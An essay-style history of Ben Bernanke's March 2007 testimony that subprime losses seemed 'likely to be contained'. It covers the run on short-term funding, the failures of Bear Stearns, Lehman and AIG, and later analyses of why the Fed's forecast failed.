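# Bernanke's 2007 judgment that subprime losses were "likely to be contained", and its use in arguments about AI risk

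## What Bernanke and other officials said in 2007

On March 28, 2007, Ben Bernanke, chairman of the US Federal Reserve, told a congressional committee that the effects of a wave of defaults on risky home loans seemed "likely to be contained". The worst financial crisis since the 1930s followed. The remark has become a stock example of official reassurance, and writers on the risks of artificial intelligence are among those who cite it, usually quoting only the last few words. Bernanke's full statement was more careful than those words alone, but its forecast was still wrong.

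The Federal Reserve (the Fed) is the central bank of the United States. Congress requires it to try to keep employment high and prices stable. Its main tool is the federal funds rate, the interest rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), a body of Fed officials that meets about every six weeks, sets the target for that rate. The Fed also supervises many banks and writes rules to protect borrowers.

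A subprime mortgage is a home loan to a borrower with a weak credit record, usually at a higher interest rate. Lenders once kept most mortgages until the borrowers had paid them off. By the 2000s, as Bernanke explained in *The Subprime Mortgage Market* (2007), a speech he gave in Chicago that May, they could easily sell the loans to financial firms, which pooled them and sold investors the incoming payments as bonds called mortgage-backed securities. The firms often divided a pool into slices, some much riskier than others, to suit different buyers. According to the transcript of the March hearing, the Joint Economic Committee's *The Economic Outlook* (2007), Senator Charles Schumer, who was in the chair, closed by complaining that the broker, the mortgage company and the first issuer of the securities each take a fee, while the risk ends up with somebody else. Bernanke replied, to laughter,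 that it was an excellent question.

### The testimony of March 28

Most of Bernanke's *The economic outlook* (2007), the statement he read to the committee, dealt with construction, business investment, exports and inflation. Two paragraphs covered subprime lending. Bernanke said that borrowers were falling behind on variable-rate subprime loans, which made up "a bit less than 10 percent of all mortgages outstanding", and that the number of early defaults on new loans cast "serious doubt" on lenders' standards for approving them. He said the implications for the housing market as a whole were "less clear", then told the committee: "At this juncture, however, the impact on the broader economy and financial markets of ..."

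Bernanke's statement contains two hedges. "At this juncture" ties the judgment to what the Fed knew in late March, and "seems likely" makes it probabilistic, although he gave no number. A few lines earlier he had spoken of "severe financial problems for many individuals and families", so he was not calling subprime lending itself healthy. He expected the effect on everything else to stay small, and he included financial markets as well as the economy, so the statement can't be defended as a remark about growth alone.

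His one stated reason was that mortgages to prime borrowers (those with good credit) and fixed-rate mortgages to borrowers of every class "continue to perform well, with low rates of delinquency". This was true at the time, and it showed that the trouble had not yet reached other homeowners. But it gave no information about the investors who held the securities or how they had paid for them.

Six paragraphs later, Bernanke listed the risks to his forecast, which popular retellings leave out. The housing correction might prove "more severe than we currently expect, perhaps exacerbated by problems in the subprime sector". There might be "greater spillover from the weakness in housing to employment and consumer spending". Business investment might stay weak. On the upside, consumers might spend more than the Fed expected. He deserves some credit for naming subprime lending as a possible source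 of further trouble. But the downside risks he named were all ways the economy might slow more than forecast, and he did not list a breakdown in the financial markets themselves.

In the questions that followed, Senator Schumer of New York said that friends in the city's financial firms were already seeing subprime defaults "creep into the prime market", and asked how likely it was that the prime market would suffer too. Bernanke answered that the Fed was watching other mortgages and other kinds of credit, such as car loans, and saw no significant sign of a spread. He said that subprime lending accounted for only a limited part of the demand for houses, and that new subprime lending, particularly some of the worst of it, seemed to have fallen already. The Fed's "best guess" was therefore that the effect on housing would be moderate and the effect on the economy "relatively small", though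 he added that he and his colleagues were "very uncertain". Schumer asked again whether he saw any of it spreading into the prime market, and Bernanke replied, "We have not".

Representative Carolyn Maloney noted that some economists were comparing the subprime collapse to the dot-com bubble in technology shares, which burst in 2000, and hoped that Bernanke would "provide some reassurance" that the comparison was wrong. Senator Sam Brownback asked about a recession. Bernanke's predecessor, Alan Greenspan, had recently put the chance of one that year at one in three, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Bernanke sees no end soon to U.S. expansion* (2007). Bernanke told Brownback that he did not see the economy heading into recession, though there were risks to the forecast. Representative Ron Paul, who blamed easy credit for the housing boom, complained that people had predicted trouble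 for years "and yet everybody gets reassured".

### What rested on the forecast

The outlook mattered because the FOMC used it to set interest rates. The committee had held its target at 5.25 percent since June 2006. Core consumer price inflation, which excludes food and energy, had reached 2.7 percent over the year to February, up from 2.1 percent a year earlier. Bernanke called its level "uncomfortably high", and the FOMC's "predominant policy concern" was that inflation would fail to come down. An expectation that the subprime losses would spread would have been a reason to cut rates. Bernanke told Representative Jim Saxton that the FOMC wanted "a bit more flexibility" but had "not shifted away from an inflation bias".

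Investors noticed that part. The previous week they had read a Fed statement as a hint of lower rates and bid up shares. On March 28 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, fell 97 points to 12,300, which The Washington Times (2007) attributed to fading hopes of a rate cut. Later accounts often give a fall of more than 100 points, as International Business Times did that day, probably before trading closed. An Associated Press story in The New York Sun, *Stocks Fall*, also cited higher oil prices and weak orders for manufactured goods. The fall is therefore poor evidence that investors disbelieved Bernanke about subprime mortgages. They seem to have believed him that the Fed saw no need to help.

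### From March to October

Bernanke's view was common among officials that month. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, had said much the same three weeks earlier. "Some of the credit issues are there, but they're largely contained", he told reporters in Tokyo on March 6, according to the trade publication Floor Daily, in *U.S. Treasury Sec. Says Housing Risk Contained* (2007). The research firm Wrightson collected remarks by Fed officials from the same weeks. Timothy Geithner, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, saw "few signs" on March 23 of a lasting effect on credit markets as a whole, though he thought it would take time to know. Gary Stern of the Minneapolis Fed had seen no spillover by March 9 either, but he warned that the forces at work had not been fully "stress tested", meaning that little was known about how the markets would behave under strain.

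In April Paulson went further and called the housing market "at or near the bottom", according to a MarketWatch report cited in *Housing Bottom Callers* (2007), a Calculated Risk blog post on premature announcements of a recovery.

Bernanke returned to the subject at length in his Chicago speech on May 17. He said the effect of the subprime trouble on the broader housing market "will likely be limited", and that the Fed did not expect "significant spillovers" to the rest of the economy or to the financial system. He did not use the word "contained", but this wording was, if anything, firmer than in March. He kept "likely" for housing, but stated the expectation for the economy and the financial system without a qualifier like "at this juncture".

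His other reasons were that jobs and incomes were growing, most homeowners had built up equity in their houses, and most mortgages, "including even subprime mortgages", were performing well. There were about 7.5 million subprime first-lien mortgages (loans with the first claim on the house), or 14 percent of all first-lien mortgages. About two-thirds of them had adjustable rates, so subprime adjustable-rate loans made up about 9 percent of all first-lien mortgages, the figure he had cited in March. About 11 percent of these adjustable-rate loans were in foreclosure or at least ninety days overdue, double the low of mid-2005. That is roughly 550,000 loans, or 1 percent of all first-lien mortgages in the country, so the problem could easily seem small to anyone who looked only at the loans. The rate had also reached 11 percent in late 2001 and early 2002, as he pointed out in a footnote, without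 causing a financial crisis.

Bernanke was less reassuring about the securities than the phrase "likely to be contained" suggests. He granted that selling loans on to investors "may have contributed to the weakening of underwriting standards", the checks on whether a borrower can repay. Some lenders had promised to buy back loans that failed early and then had too little money to do it. But he thought the market was correcting itself. Collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), securities assembled from slices of other securities, were taking fewer subprime loans, and investment banks and hedge funds had begun "to fill the void". He said there was "no serious broader spillover" to banks and thrifts.

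By July Bernanke's tone had changed. In the prepared text of his *Semiannual Monetary Policy Report to the Congress* (2007), which he read to a House committee on July 18 and to a Senate committee the next day, he said that conditions in the subprime sector "have deteriorated significantly" and that the problems of distressed homeowners and their communities would probably "get worse before they get better". He also said that investors had grown warier of some other kinds of debt. The text does not forecast that subprime losses would be contained, and it uses the word "contained" only once, about the public's expectations of inflation. Even so, the outlook for the economy had barely changed. FOMC members expected growth of about 2.25 to 2.5 percent in 2007, a quarter of a point less than in February, and somewhat more in 2008. The interest rate was still 5.25 percent, and inflation was still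 the predominant concern.

The loss figure that people attach to this testimony comes from an answer Bernanke gave on July 19, not from his prepared text. Senator Richard Shelby had asked how rating agencies could give their highest grade to securities built on poor loans. "Some estimates are on the order of between $50 billion and $100 billion", Bernanke replied, according to the transcript, the Senate Banking Committee's *Federal Reserve's Second Monetary Policy Report for 2007* (2008). He did not say whose estimates they were or adopt them as the Fed's own. Within hours, reporters had changed the claim. The trade magazine Builder, in *Bernanke Puts Losses from Subprime Shakeout at $50-$100 Billion*, wrote that the Fed "expects" losses in that range. CNNMoney's *Bernanke* (2007) carried a headline that losses could top $100 billion, the upper end of his range. That amount was less than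 1 percent of annual US output.

At the same hearing, Senator Jack Reed told Bernanke that two hedge funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns were now worth almost nothing, and that price falls in an index of subprime bonds had spread to those with the top ratings. He asked what the Fed was doing to ensure that firms valued such assets properly. Bernanke said that the Fed had no authority over the rating agencies and that the market would "find solutions". He told Senator Robert Bennett that the Fed had so far "not seen significant spillovers from the housing sector". This described what he had seen so far, whereas four months earlier, in March, he had predicted that the damage would not spread.

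Paulson kept the old wording longer. On August 1, in Beijing, he again called the fallout largely contained, Reuters reported in *Paulson Says Subprime Woes Contained* (2007). Shares fell across Europe and Asia that day after a large American mortgage lender warned that it might have to sell off its assets. He dropped the wording in the autumn, telling law students in Washington on October 16 that the housing correction was "not ending as quickly as it might have appeared late last year" and was now "the most significant current risk to our economy". The real-estate news service Inman (2007) described this as his most sobering view to date.

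### How the hedges fell away

Most people know Bernanke's remark as "subprime is contained", but he did not say that in his March testimony. That version is closer to what Paulson said, which was about the present and qualified only with "largely". People began confusing the two men's phrases early. On July 18 Calculated Risk, in *Testimony of Chairman Ben S. Bernanke* (2007), remarked that the problems were "no longer 'largely contained'". The blogger had noticed a real change in Bernanke's language, but "largely contained" was Paulson's phrase from Tokyo, whereas Bernanke had said "likely to be contained" in March.

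Some headlines left out Bernanke's qualifications. Builder's *Bernanke*, an article on the May speech, quoted him accurately under the title "Subprime Fallout Won't Spread". Years later, The Christian Science Monitor's *The Fed speaks*, a list of occasions when Fed chairmen had moved markets, headed its entry on the March testimony "Risks are 'contained'". The quotation below that heading kept "seems likely" but left out "At this juncture".

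The difference matters for judging Bernanke as a forecaster. "Subprime is contained" is a claim of fact, while "seems likely to be contained" allows for the other outcome. One bad outcome cannot show that a probability was wrong, especially when the speaker never gave a number. The difference matters less for judging how legislators understood the Fed's testimony. In July, Shelby, one of those legislators, summed up what he and his colleagues had heard so far: "We have been told that the problem is largely isolated and contained". He added that he was worried it might not be.

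## How subprime losses became a general financial crisis

When Shelby said this, lenders had already brought down the two Bear Stearns hedge funds that Reed mentioned at the same hearing. The funds had been big buyers of CDOs, using money borrowed through repurchase agreements, or repos. A repo is in effect a very short loan with a security as collateral. The borrower sells the security to the lender and agrees to buy it back, usually the next day, at a slightly higher price. The lender advances a little less than the security is worth, and the difference is called the haircut. With a 10 percent haircut, a borrower can raise 90 cents against a bond worth $1.

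Samuel Molinaro, a Bear Stearns executive, described the funds' last weeks to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC, 2010), which Congress set up to investigate the crisis. As CDO prices fell, the repo lenders made margin calls (demands for more cash or collateral). They refused a request for a standstill, and Merrill Lynch was the first to seize collateral. Bear Stearns pledged $3.2 billion to one of the funds in June and liquidated both on July 31, according to the timeline in *Looking Back* (2017), an anniversary essay on the economics blog Money and Banking.

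Firms built these CDOs from the riskier slices of mortgage-backed securities, which were hard to sell singly. About 80 percent of the new CDO slices still carried high ratings, according to *Origins of the Crisis*, a chapter in the history published by the FDIC, the agency that insures American bank deposits. If some pools of mortgages lost money, others were expected to go on paying. The rating agencies' models relied on data from years when house prices had fallen only in some states. When prices fell nationwide, the pools lost money together. The agencies downgraded such products more than 8,000 times in 2007, eight times as often as in 2006, and almost 40,000 times in the first nine months of 2008.

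### The run on commercial paper

Asset-backed commercial paper was the next source of money to dry up. These are short-term IOUs that the issuer repays out of the income from a pool of loans or bonds. Banks had set up separate legal entities, including structured investment vehicles (SIVs), to issue this paper at low interest and buy longer-term securities that paid more. Because these entities were off the banks' balance sheets, the banks could hold less capital against them. But the entities' debts came due in weeks or months while their assets took years to mature, so they had to keep selling new paper to pay off the old.

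On July 30 IKB, a medium-sized German bank, announced that it needed a rescue because its vehicle, Rhineland, could no longer sell its commercial paper. Bernanke (2010) pointed out in testimony to the FCIC that none of Rhineland's securities was in default and only some had any link to subprime loans. The buyers of its paper worried about what would happen if the rating agencies downgraded the securities.

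On August 9 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three of its funds. It announced that trading in parts of the American market had stopped and that it could no longer put a fair price on some assets "regardless of their quality or credit rating". BNP's investors did not know how much they had left, as they would have if the funds had reported a loss, and anyone with similar securities now had reason to doubt their value too. The interest rates that banks charged one another jumped that day, and the European Central Bank lent a record €95 billion. Money and Banking dates the start of the crisis to this announcement, though other accounts choose the peak in house prices in 2006 or the failure of Lehman Brothers in 2008.

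The amount of asset-backed commercial paper outstanding in the United States fell by almost $200 billion in August. The 36 SIVs, which held almost $400 billion in assets, had come through every credit squeeze since 1988. They lost their funding even though most had little exposure to subprime mortgages, according to the FCIC's final report (quoted by Crane Data, a publisher of news on money market funds).

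Following the economist Gary Gorton, Bernanke explained this as a run like those on banks before deposit insurance. People who buy commercial paper want safety and quick access to their money, and earn little extra for taking risks. If they begin to doubt a borrower, it is easier to stop lending than to examine thousands of mortgages. Even a lender who knows that the borrower is sound may do better to stop lending, because few firms can survive if they have to sell everything quickly. Gorton compares this to news that some of the country's hamburger meat is contaminated. Most shoppers can't test the meat, so they stop buying any of it for a while.

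Securities had spread mortgage losses across the world, and even the heads of some large companies did not know how much their companies stood to lose. At a hearing in November 2007, Representative Maloney told Bernanke that the chairman of General Motors had admitted the day before that he could not accurately state the company's exposure to subprime losses at GMAC, its finance arm.

The run reached the banks because many had guaranteed their vehicles' funding, and now had to lend to the vehicles or take the assets back onto their own books. Banks held on to their cash and charged more to lend to each other. European banks' vehicles owed dollars, which European central banks could not create, so in December the Fed began supplying dollars to those central banks to lend to their banks.

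Loans to large, risky companies were also a source of alarm. In June 2007 lenders abruptly stopped making new ones, and some commercial paper vehicles held securities made from such loans. Bernanke judged that neither the subprime losses nor the corporate loan losses were big enough alone to threaten the world's financial system. Short-term lenders might have taken fright that summer even if fewer subprime borrowers had defaulted, which complicates the usual story.

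### How forced sales spread the losses

A firm that can't renew its loans has to sell assets. How much it has to sell depends on its leverage, the ratio of its assets to its own capital. According to the FDIC, the five major investment banks had ratios as high as 40 in 2007. The illustrative figures below assume that each firm starts with $1 of its own capital, asset prices fall by 3 percent, and the firm then sells enough assets to return to its original ratio, using the proceeds to repay debt.

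| | $30 of assets per $1 of capital | $10 of assets per $1 of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed money | $29.00 | $9.00 |
| Loss when prices fall 3 percent | $0.90 | $0.30 |
| Assets after the fall | $29.10 | $9.70 |
| Capital left | $0.10 | $0.70 |
| Assets the firm can hold at its old ratio | $3.00 | $7.00 |
| Assets it must sell | $26.10 | $2.70 |
| Share of its remaining assets | 90 percent | 28 percent |

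If the price of its assets falls by a fraction f, a firm with leverage L has to sell L × (L − 1) × f dollars of assets for each dollar of capital it began with to return to that leverage, as long as the loss does not wipe it out. The sale grows roughly with the square of leverage, so tripling leverage from 10 to 30 makes the sale nearly ten times as large.

The table also assumes that the firm can sell at the new price. The firm in the first column has 10 cents of capital left and $26.10 of assets to sell, so if buyers pay 0.4 percent less than that price, it is insolvent. It could instead raise 90 cents of new capital, but that is nearly as much as it started with, and investors are least willing to provide it at such times. The example overstates what most firms would do, because they hold assets whose prices don't all fall together, and some can put off selling until prices recover, although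 a firm that borrows overnight can wait only while its lenders keep renewing its loans.

Accounting rules spread the losses to other firms. When a distressed seller accepted a low price, firms that had to value their assets at market prices wrote down their own holdings, even if they had sold nothing and owned no subprime loans. Their lenders then made margin calls, which led to more sales.

Lenders could also force sales by raising the haircut, even if prices had not moved. A firm with $10 of its own money can hold $100 of bonds at a haircut of 10 percent. If its lenders raise the haircut to 20 percent, it can hold only $50 and has to sell half. In *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response*, Bernanke (2012) described how forced sales lowered prices and made them more volatile, which gave repo lenders reason to ask for still higher haircuts or stop lending altogether. He said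 that this loop was in full force around the near failure of Bear Stearns in March 2008 and again that September.

### Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and AIG

Bear Stearns had large mortgage holdings besides its two failed funds. On March 11, 2008, it reported a cash cushion of $17 billion to its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Washington Times (2008) reported that hedge funds that kept money with the firm and other trading partners began to pull out, and that the cushion was gone by March 13. That day the firm told the Fed that it was about to go bankrupt.

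In normal times the Fed could lend only to banks and similar institutions that take deposits. It used emergency powers to provide $30 billion of financing so that the bank JPMorgan Chase could buy Bear Stearns, a large securities dealer. It also opened its emergency lending to other large dealers. Bernanke said Bear Stearns's bankruptcy would have meant a "chaotic unwinding" of thousands of contracts with other firms.

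Asset prices kept falling that summer. On September 7 the Treasury took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies at the center of American mortgage finance. Within days lenders were refusing repo funding to Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with heavy mortgage holdings, and asking for more collateral on what it already owed. This time officials failed to arrange a purchase, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy on September 15. Lenders who had assumed after Bear Stearns that the government would step in now had to consider which firm might fail next.

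The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund, had lent to Lehman. Money market funds invest in short-term debt and aim to keep each share worth $1, so many savers treat them like bank accounts, although they have no deposit insurance. When the fund marked its shares down to 97 cents, investors rushed to leave other funds too, withdrawing a net $169 billion from money market funds that week. These funds were large buyers of commercial paper, so borrowers with no connection to Lehman also lost a source of credit. The Treasury stopped the run by guaranteeing the funds' shares for a year.

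The insurer American International Group (AIG) ran out of cash the day after Lehman's bankruptcy. It had sold credit default swaps, contracts in which it took a fee and promised to cover the buyer's losses if a security defaulted. Its swaps covered about $80 billion of mortgage-related securities, according to Econlib, an online economics encyclopedia. AIG's analysts had put the chance of default at practically zero. But the contracts also let buyers demand collateral if the securities weakened or AIG's own credit rating fell. Both had happened, so AIG needed billions in cash for securities that were not in default. The Fed lent it $85 billion and took a stake of about 80 percent.

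Later that month Washington Mutual, a savings bank with $307 billion in assets, became the largest bank failure in American history. Congress voted down a $700 billion rescue fund, then passed it on a second vote after share prices fell heavily. The strain lasted well into 2009. The extra interest that banks charged each other for three-month loans had jumped on August 9, 2007, and did not fall below that level until after May 7, 2009, when the Fed published the results of tests of how large banks would fare in a deeper recession.

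### What the crisis cost

In July 2007 Bernanke cited estimates of $50 billion to $100 billion for subprime losses. The International Monetary Fund estimated total losses of about $945 billion in April 2008, and a year later it estimated losses of $2.7 trillion on loans and securities that originated in the United States. The IMF's estimates aren't directly comparable with the ones Bernanke cited, because they covered many kinds of credit, including loans that went bad because of the recession. Much of the increase was therefore a result of the crisis.

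Bernanke noted that subprime losses alone were smaller than what world stock markets can lose in a day without obvious harm. He also compared the housing bust with the dot-com bust, which destroyed more than $8 trillion of paper wealth but led to only a short, mild recession. By 2012, the fall in house prices had wiped out nearly $7 trillion. He thought the main difference between the two busts was who bore the losses. Many kinds of investors had owned technology shares, while the mortgage losses fell heavily on banks, securities dealers and investment vehicles that had borrowed most of what they invested.

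US output fell by about 4 percent between the end of 2007 and the middle of 2009. Employers cut about 8.7 million jobs between early 2008 and early 2010, and unemployment rose from 4.7 percent in October 2007 to 10 percent two years later. By the time the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission published its report in January 2011, about four million families had lost their homes to foreclosure.

Economists disagree about how much of this the panic caused. Atif Mian and Amir Sufi stress household debt, because families had borrowed heavily against their houses and cut their spending when prices fell. In *The Real Effects of Disrupted Credit* (2018), Bernanke tested the two explanations against each other. He used daily market data to separate four parts of the crisis: lost confidence in subprime mortgages, the run on short-term funding, the panic in securitization markets, and doubts about banks'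 solvency. He then tested how well each predicted monthly economic figures from 2006 to 2012. The run and the securitization panic predicted them far better than the housing measures or doubts about solvency did. This result supports the panic explanation, but predicting a fall in output does not establish what caused it, and Bernanke was also defending the bank rescues he had helped to lead. He accepted that household debt had probably made the downturn worse.

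### The hearings of November 2007 and April 2008

Bernanke returned to the Joint Economic Committee on November 8, 2007. Schumer recalled the March hearing and said Bernanke would surely admit that the subprime trouble had not been contained but had "proved to be a contagion". Bernanke reported that the economy had grown at an average annual rate of nearly 4 percent over the previous two quarters. Both men had a point, because in November, the month before the recession began, the damage to financial markets was plain but had barely reached output or jobs.

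On April 2, 2008, two weeks after the rescue of Bear Stearns, Bernanke told the same committee that "a recession is possible" and that the economy might contract slightly in the first half of the year. He expected growth to return in the second half. According to The Washington Times, he now described how trouble at one firm could spread, saying that the effects of letting Bear Stearns fail "would have been felt throughout the economy". But he said of another such rescue, "I do not expect a repeat of this episode". Other investment firms, including Lehman Brothers, could now borrow from the Fed, which the newspaper gave as one reason for his confidence.

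## Why the judgment failed, and whether it could have been better

Bernanke based his March 2007 forecast on three beliefs: that house prices would not fall far, that subprime losses would be manageable if they did, and that the financial system could absorb losses of that size. In September 2010 Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a member of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, asked him what the forecast had rested on. The commission's transcript, *Too Big to Fail* (2010), records his reply that people had not been contemplating a fall of 25 to 30 percent in house prices. He had thought that losses on subprime adjustable-rate mortgages were unlikely to exceed $300 billion to $400 billion even in very bad scenarios, which was less than 1 percent of the value of shares worldwide, about $60 trillion. He had not recognized how far flaws in the system would "amplify the initial shock from subprime".

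He was wrong about house prices and wrong about the financial system, but his ceiling for subprime losses was about right.

### House prices and subprime losses

Some of the best evidence on what experts expected comes from a report that Lehman Brothers sent its clients in August 2005. It forecast losses on a pool of subprime loans under five house-price scenarios and gave each scenario a probability. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) reproduces the figures.

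| Lehman's scenario | House prices | Probability | Forecast loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Rise 11 percent a year for the life of the pool | 15 percent | 1.4 percent |
| (No name) | Rise 8 percent a year for the life of the pool | 15 percent | 3.2 percent |
| Base | Growth slows to 5 percent a year by the end of 2005 | 50 percent | 5.6 percent |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then rise 5 percent a year | 15 percent | 11.1 percent |
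| Meltdown | Fall 5 percent a year for three years, then rise 5 percent a year | 5 percent | 17.1 percent |

The analysts knew that subprime loans were risky. Losses on a typical pool of prime loans were a fraction of 1 percent. If lenders recover half of what they are owed when they foreclose, a loss of 17.1 percent means foreclosure on about a third of the loans. Only the meltdown scenario threatened any of the top-rated securities.

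Prices then fell further than the meltdown scenario assumed. Its three years of 5 percent declines come to about 14 percent, roughly half the fall that Bernanke said nobody had contemplated. By 2012 analysts expected losses of about 22 percent on an index made up largely of loans from the second half of 2005, which is what one would expect from the Lehman figures for a fall of that size. Analysts at other banks had also understood the connection between home prices and losses, and a UBS presentation from the same autumn was subtitled "Its (Almost) All About Home Prices".

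The probabilities were the weak part. Lehman's analysts gave an 80 percent chance to house prices growing by at least 5 percent a year and a 5 percent chance to any fall. These numbers had little support in history. The economist Robert Shiller had calculated that American house prices rose by less than 1 percent a year after inflation between 1890 and 2004.

Weighting the five losses by their probabilities gives an expected loss of 6 percent, 16 percentage points below the eventual figure. If the analysts had known only that the meltdown scenario was coming, they would have forecast 17.1 percent. So about 11 of the 16 points came from the probabilities assigned to the scenarios, and much of the rest came from prices falling further than in the worst scenario.

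The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2013), found this bewildering. He thought the analysts had correctly answered the hard question of what happens to the bonds if home prices fall, but had got the easy question of whether record price rises can go on forever wrong. One of his readers, Patri Friedman, thought the question about prices was the harder one. Working out losses for a given path of prices is a modeling exercise, while predicting the path means predicting incomes, inflation and much else about the economy. Friedman seems right about forecasting in general, though doubting that prices will rise 8 percent a year indefinitely takes less skill than predicting when they will fall.

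Bernanke also had information in March 2007 that Lehman's analysts lacked in August 2005, because house prices had already started to fall. But many specialists treated the decline as a pause. On March 12, sixteen days before his testimony, JPMorgan analysts titled a report on house prices "Continued stabilization". In September they wrote "Near bottom", and in November "UGLY! Double digit declines in August and September". Bernanke's view of house prices was close to that of the specialists, so his mistake was an ordinary one, but this also means that the Fed added little to what the market already believed.

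Foote and colleagues argue that those people believed what they wrote, because the firms closest to subprime lending lost the most. By June 2008 Citigroup had lost $42.9 billion on mortgages and Merrill Lynch $37.1 billion. Bear Stearns executives had put their own money into the two funds that failed. On this view, borrowers, bankers and investors all shared the optimism, and better disclosure would not have corrected it.

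Two of the three economists worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston and the third at the Atlanta Fed, and an account in which nearly everyone made the same honest mistake suits a regulator like the Fed. *Must-Read*, a short comment on the website of the Washington research group Equitable Growth, objected that other people's errors do not excuse the officials who oversaw mortgages. The economists also describe a market "awash in information", but Bernanke told the commission that investors who wanted to do their own analysis often found the necessary information difficult or impossible to get.

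His estimate of the possible losses held up better than his view of house prices. Borrowers owed a little more than $1 trillion on subprime mortgages, so a loss of 22 percent would be about $220 billion. Later loans did worse. Among subprime adjustable-rate loans of the most common type, two-thirds of those made in 2007 fell at least ninety days behind, compared with 45 percent of those made in 2005. But even if lenders had lost a third of all subprime debt, the total would have been around $350 billion, still within his range.

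This defense has two weaknesses. First, Bernanke gave the range of $300 billion to $400 billion in 2010, whereas the estimates he quoted to senators in July 2007 went no higher than $100 billion. He may have had a worst case in mind in 2010 and a central estimate in 2007, but he did not say so. Second, the crisis itself caused part of the losses. Bernanke said in a footnote to his written testimony that they would not have been nearly so large if the financial system had not been so fragile, because the panic damaged the economy and pushed house prices down further. Anyone who estimated subprime losses from an assumed path of house prices, as Lehman's analysts did, would have missed this effect.

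### The weaknesses in the financial system

In his testimony Bernanke distinguished triggers, the events that start a crisis, from vulnerabilities, the weaknesses that let it spread. Subprime losses were the most prominent trigger. The vulnerabilities included firms' dependence on short-term loans, heavy borrowing, poor risk management and gaps in regulation. With this distinction he could say he had judged the trigger fairly well but missed the vulnerabilities. The reason he gave in March for expecting containment, that other mortgages were performing well, concerned only the trigger.

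Some vulnerabilities were hard to see. Byron Georgiou, another member of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, recalled that the heads of AIG had testified they did not know their swaps let buyers demand collateral. Citigroup's leaders had testified that they did not know their bank had promised to take back certain mortgage securities if investors could not sell them. The bank took back $25 billion of them in one day, an amount equal to a third of its capital. If these executives were telling the truth, an outside economist could hardly have known about these obligations.

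But other weaknesses were on the public record. Bernanke noted that repo borrowing by American securities dealers had grown to two and a half times its size in the four years before the crisis. The Fed had also seen how one firm's troubles could spread in 1998, when it arranged for banks to rescue Long-Term Capital Management, a heavily indebted hedge fund. Yet according to VoxEU, a website where economists summarize their research, only 12 of the 14,253 documents the Federal Reserve System published between 1998 and 2008 mentioned the case. Very few discussed CDOs or credit default swaps.

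Bernanke blamed this partly on the law. Congress had told the Fed to look after the soundness of individual banks, no agency had the job of watching the system as a whole, and the Fed did not supervise investment banks or AIG. He called systemic risks "emergent properties", meaning that they arise from how firms interact and may not show up in any one firm. Bank supervisors had also come to focus on whether firms had good systems for measuring risk, and did less to measure the risks directly. These are fair explanations of why the Fed did not act earlier, but weaker explanations of the forecast, since no law stopped the Fed's economists from studying who had lent to whom.

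Bernanke was more critical of the Fed's record in protecting borrowers, and agreed that this was its "most severe failure" in the episode. Phil Angelides, the commission's chairman, pointed out that the rules the Fed adopted in 2001 against abusive lending had ended up covering only 1 percent of loans. Bernanke said the Fed had been slow to respond partly because it did not supervise many of the lenders and so did not see clearly what they were doing. Stronger supervision might therefore have improved the Fed's forecast as well as the quality of the loans.

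In 2018 Bernanke compared the failure to foresee the crisis to the collapse of a bridge, which should lead people to improve design and inspection rather than rethink physics. Economists had understood panics since the nineteenth century, but they had not noticed that an old-fashioned panic could happen in new kinds of institution. The comparison defends economic theory better than it defends the Fed, which was responsible for some of the inspection. Few people were better placed to recognize a run than Bernanke, who had spent years before joining the Fed studying the Great Depression and financial crises, his "bread and butter", as he told the commission.

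He considered a later mistake more serious for economics. Fed forecasts made after the panic began badly underestimated how far unemployment would rise in 2009, including in scenarios meant to represent extreme financial stress. The standard models could not adequately represent a breakdown in lending. So even if someone at the Fed had predicted the panic in March 2007, its models would probably have shown a fairly mild effect on the economy.

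### What officials said in private

The FOMC publishes transcripts of its meetings about five years later, so researchers can check whether officials privately feared something they would not admit. The transcripts suggest that they did not. *Seeing Like the Fed* (Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz, 2017) found that the committee generally interpreted worrying facts favorably and treated those that did not fit as minor or normal. A summary of an earlier version of the study, Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014), reports surprisingly little recognition of a serious crisis as late as December 2007. The committee had cut its interest rate by a full percentage point by then, so its members knew that markets were under strain, but they had not grasped where it was leading.

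Fligstein and colleagues, who are sociologists, attribute this to the committee's training in macroeconomics, which deals with totals such as output, employment and inflation. The members saw foreclosures as a drag on construction and consumer spending. Their theory had no obvious place for the securities built on the mortgages or the firms that borrowed overnight to hold them, so they did not connect the two. This explanation fits the risks Bernanke listed in his March testimony.

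In another study of the transcripts, Golub, Kaya and Reay concluded that Fed officials and staff knew about the relevant developments in financial markets but seldom paid attention to them. Inattention is perhaps easier to fix than ignorance. But both studies were done with hindsight. Researchers who know what happened can pick out the facts that mattered from thousands of pages in which officials also discussed oil prices, wages and exports.

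Bernanke's reassurance in March 2007 was very probably sincere. FOMC members may choose their words carefully because they know the public will eventually read the transcripts, but it is hard to see why anyone privately alarmed would leave a record of having noticed nothing.

### The people who gave warnings

Several economists had been less confident. Dean Baker, an economist at a Washington think tank, had been calling the housing market a bubble since 2002. Shiller warned in 2005 that houses were overpriced. Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), told a gathering of central bankers in August 2005 that pay schemes in finance rewarded managers for taking hidden tail risks, and that banks might stop lending to each other in a crisis. In September 2006 Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, told an audience at the IMF to expect a housing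 bust, a deep recession and serious trouble at financial firms.

Shiller and Baker were mainly right about house prices, and Rajan about the fragility of finance. Roubini came closest to combining the two warnings. Someone who accepted only Shiller's point might still have agreed with Bernanke that the financial system would cope, and Rajan's alone was not enough to predict where the trouble would start.

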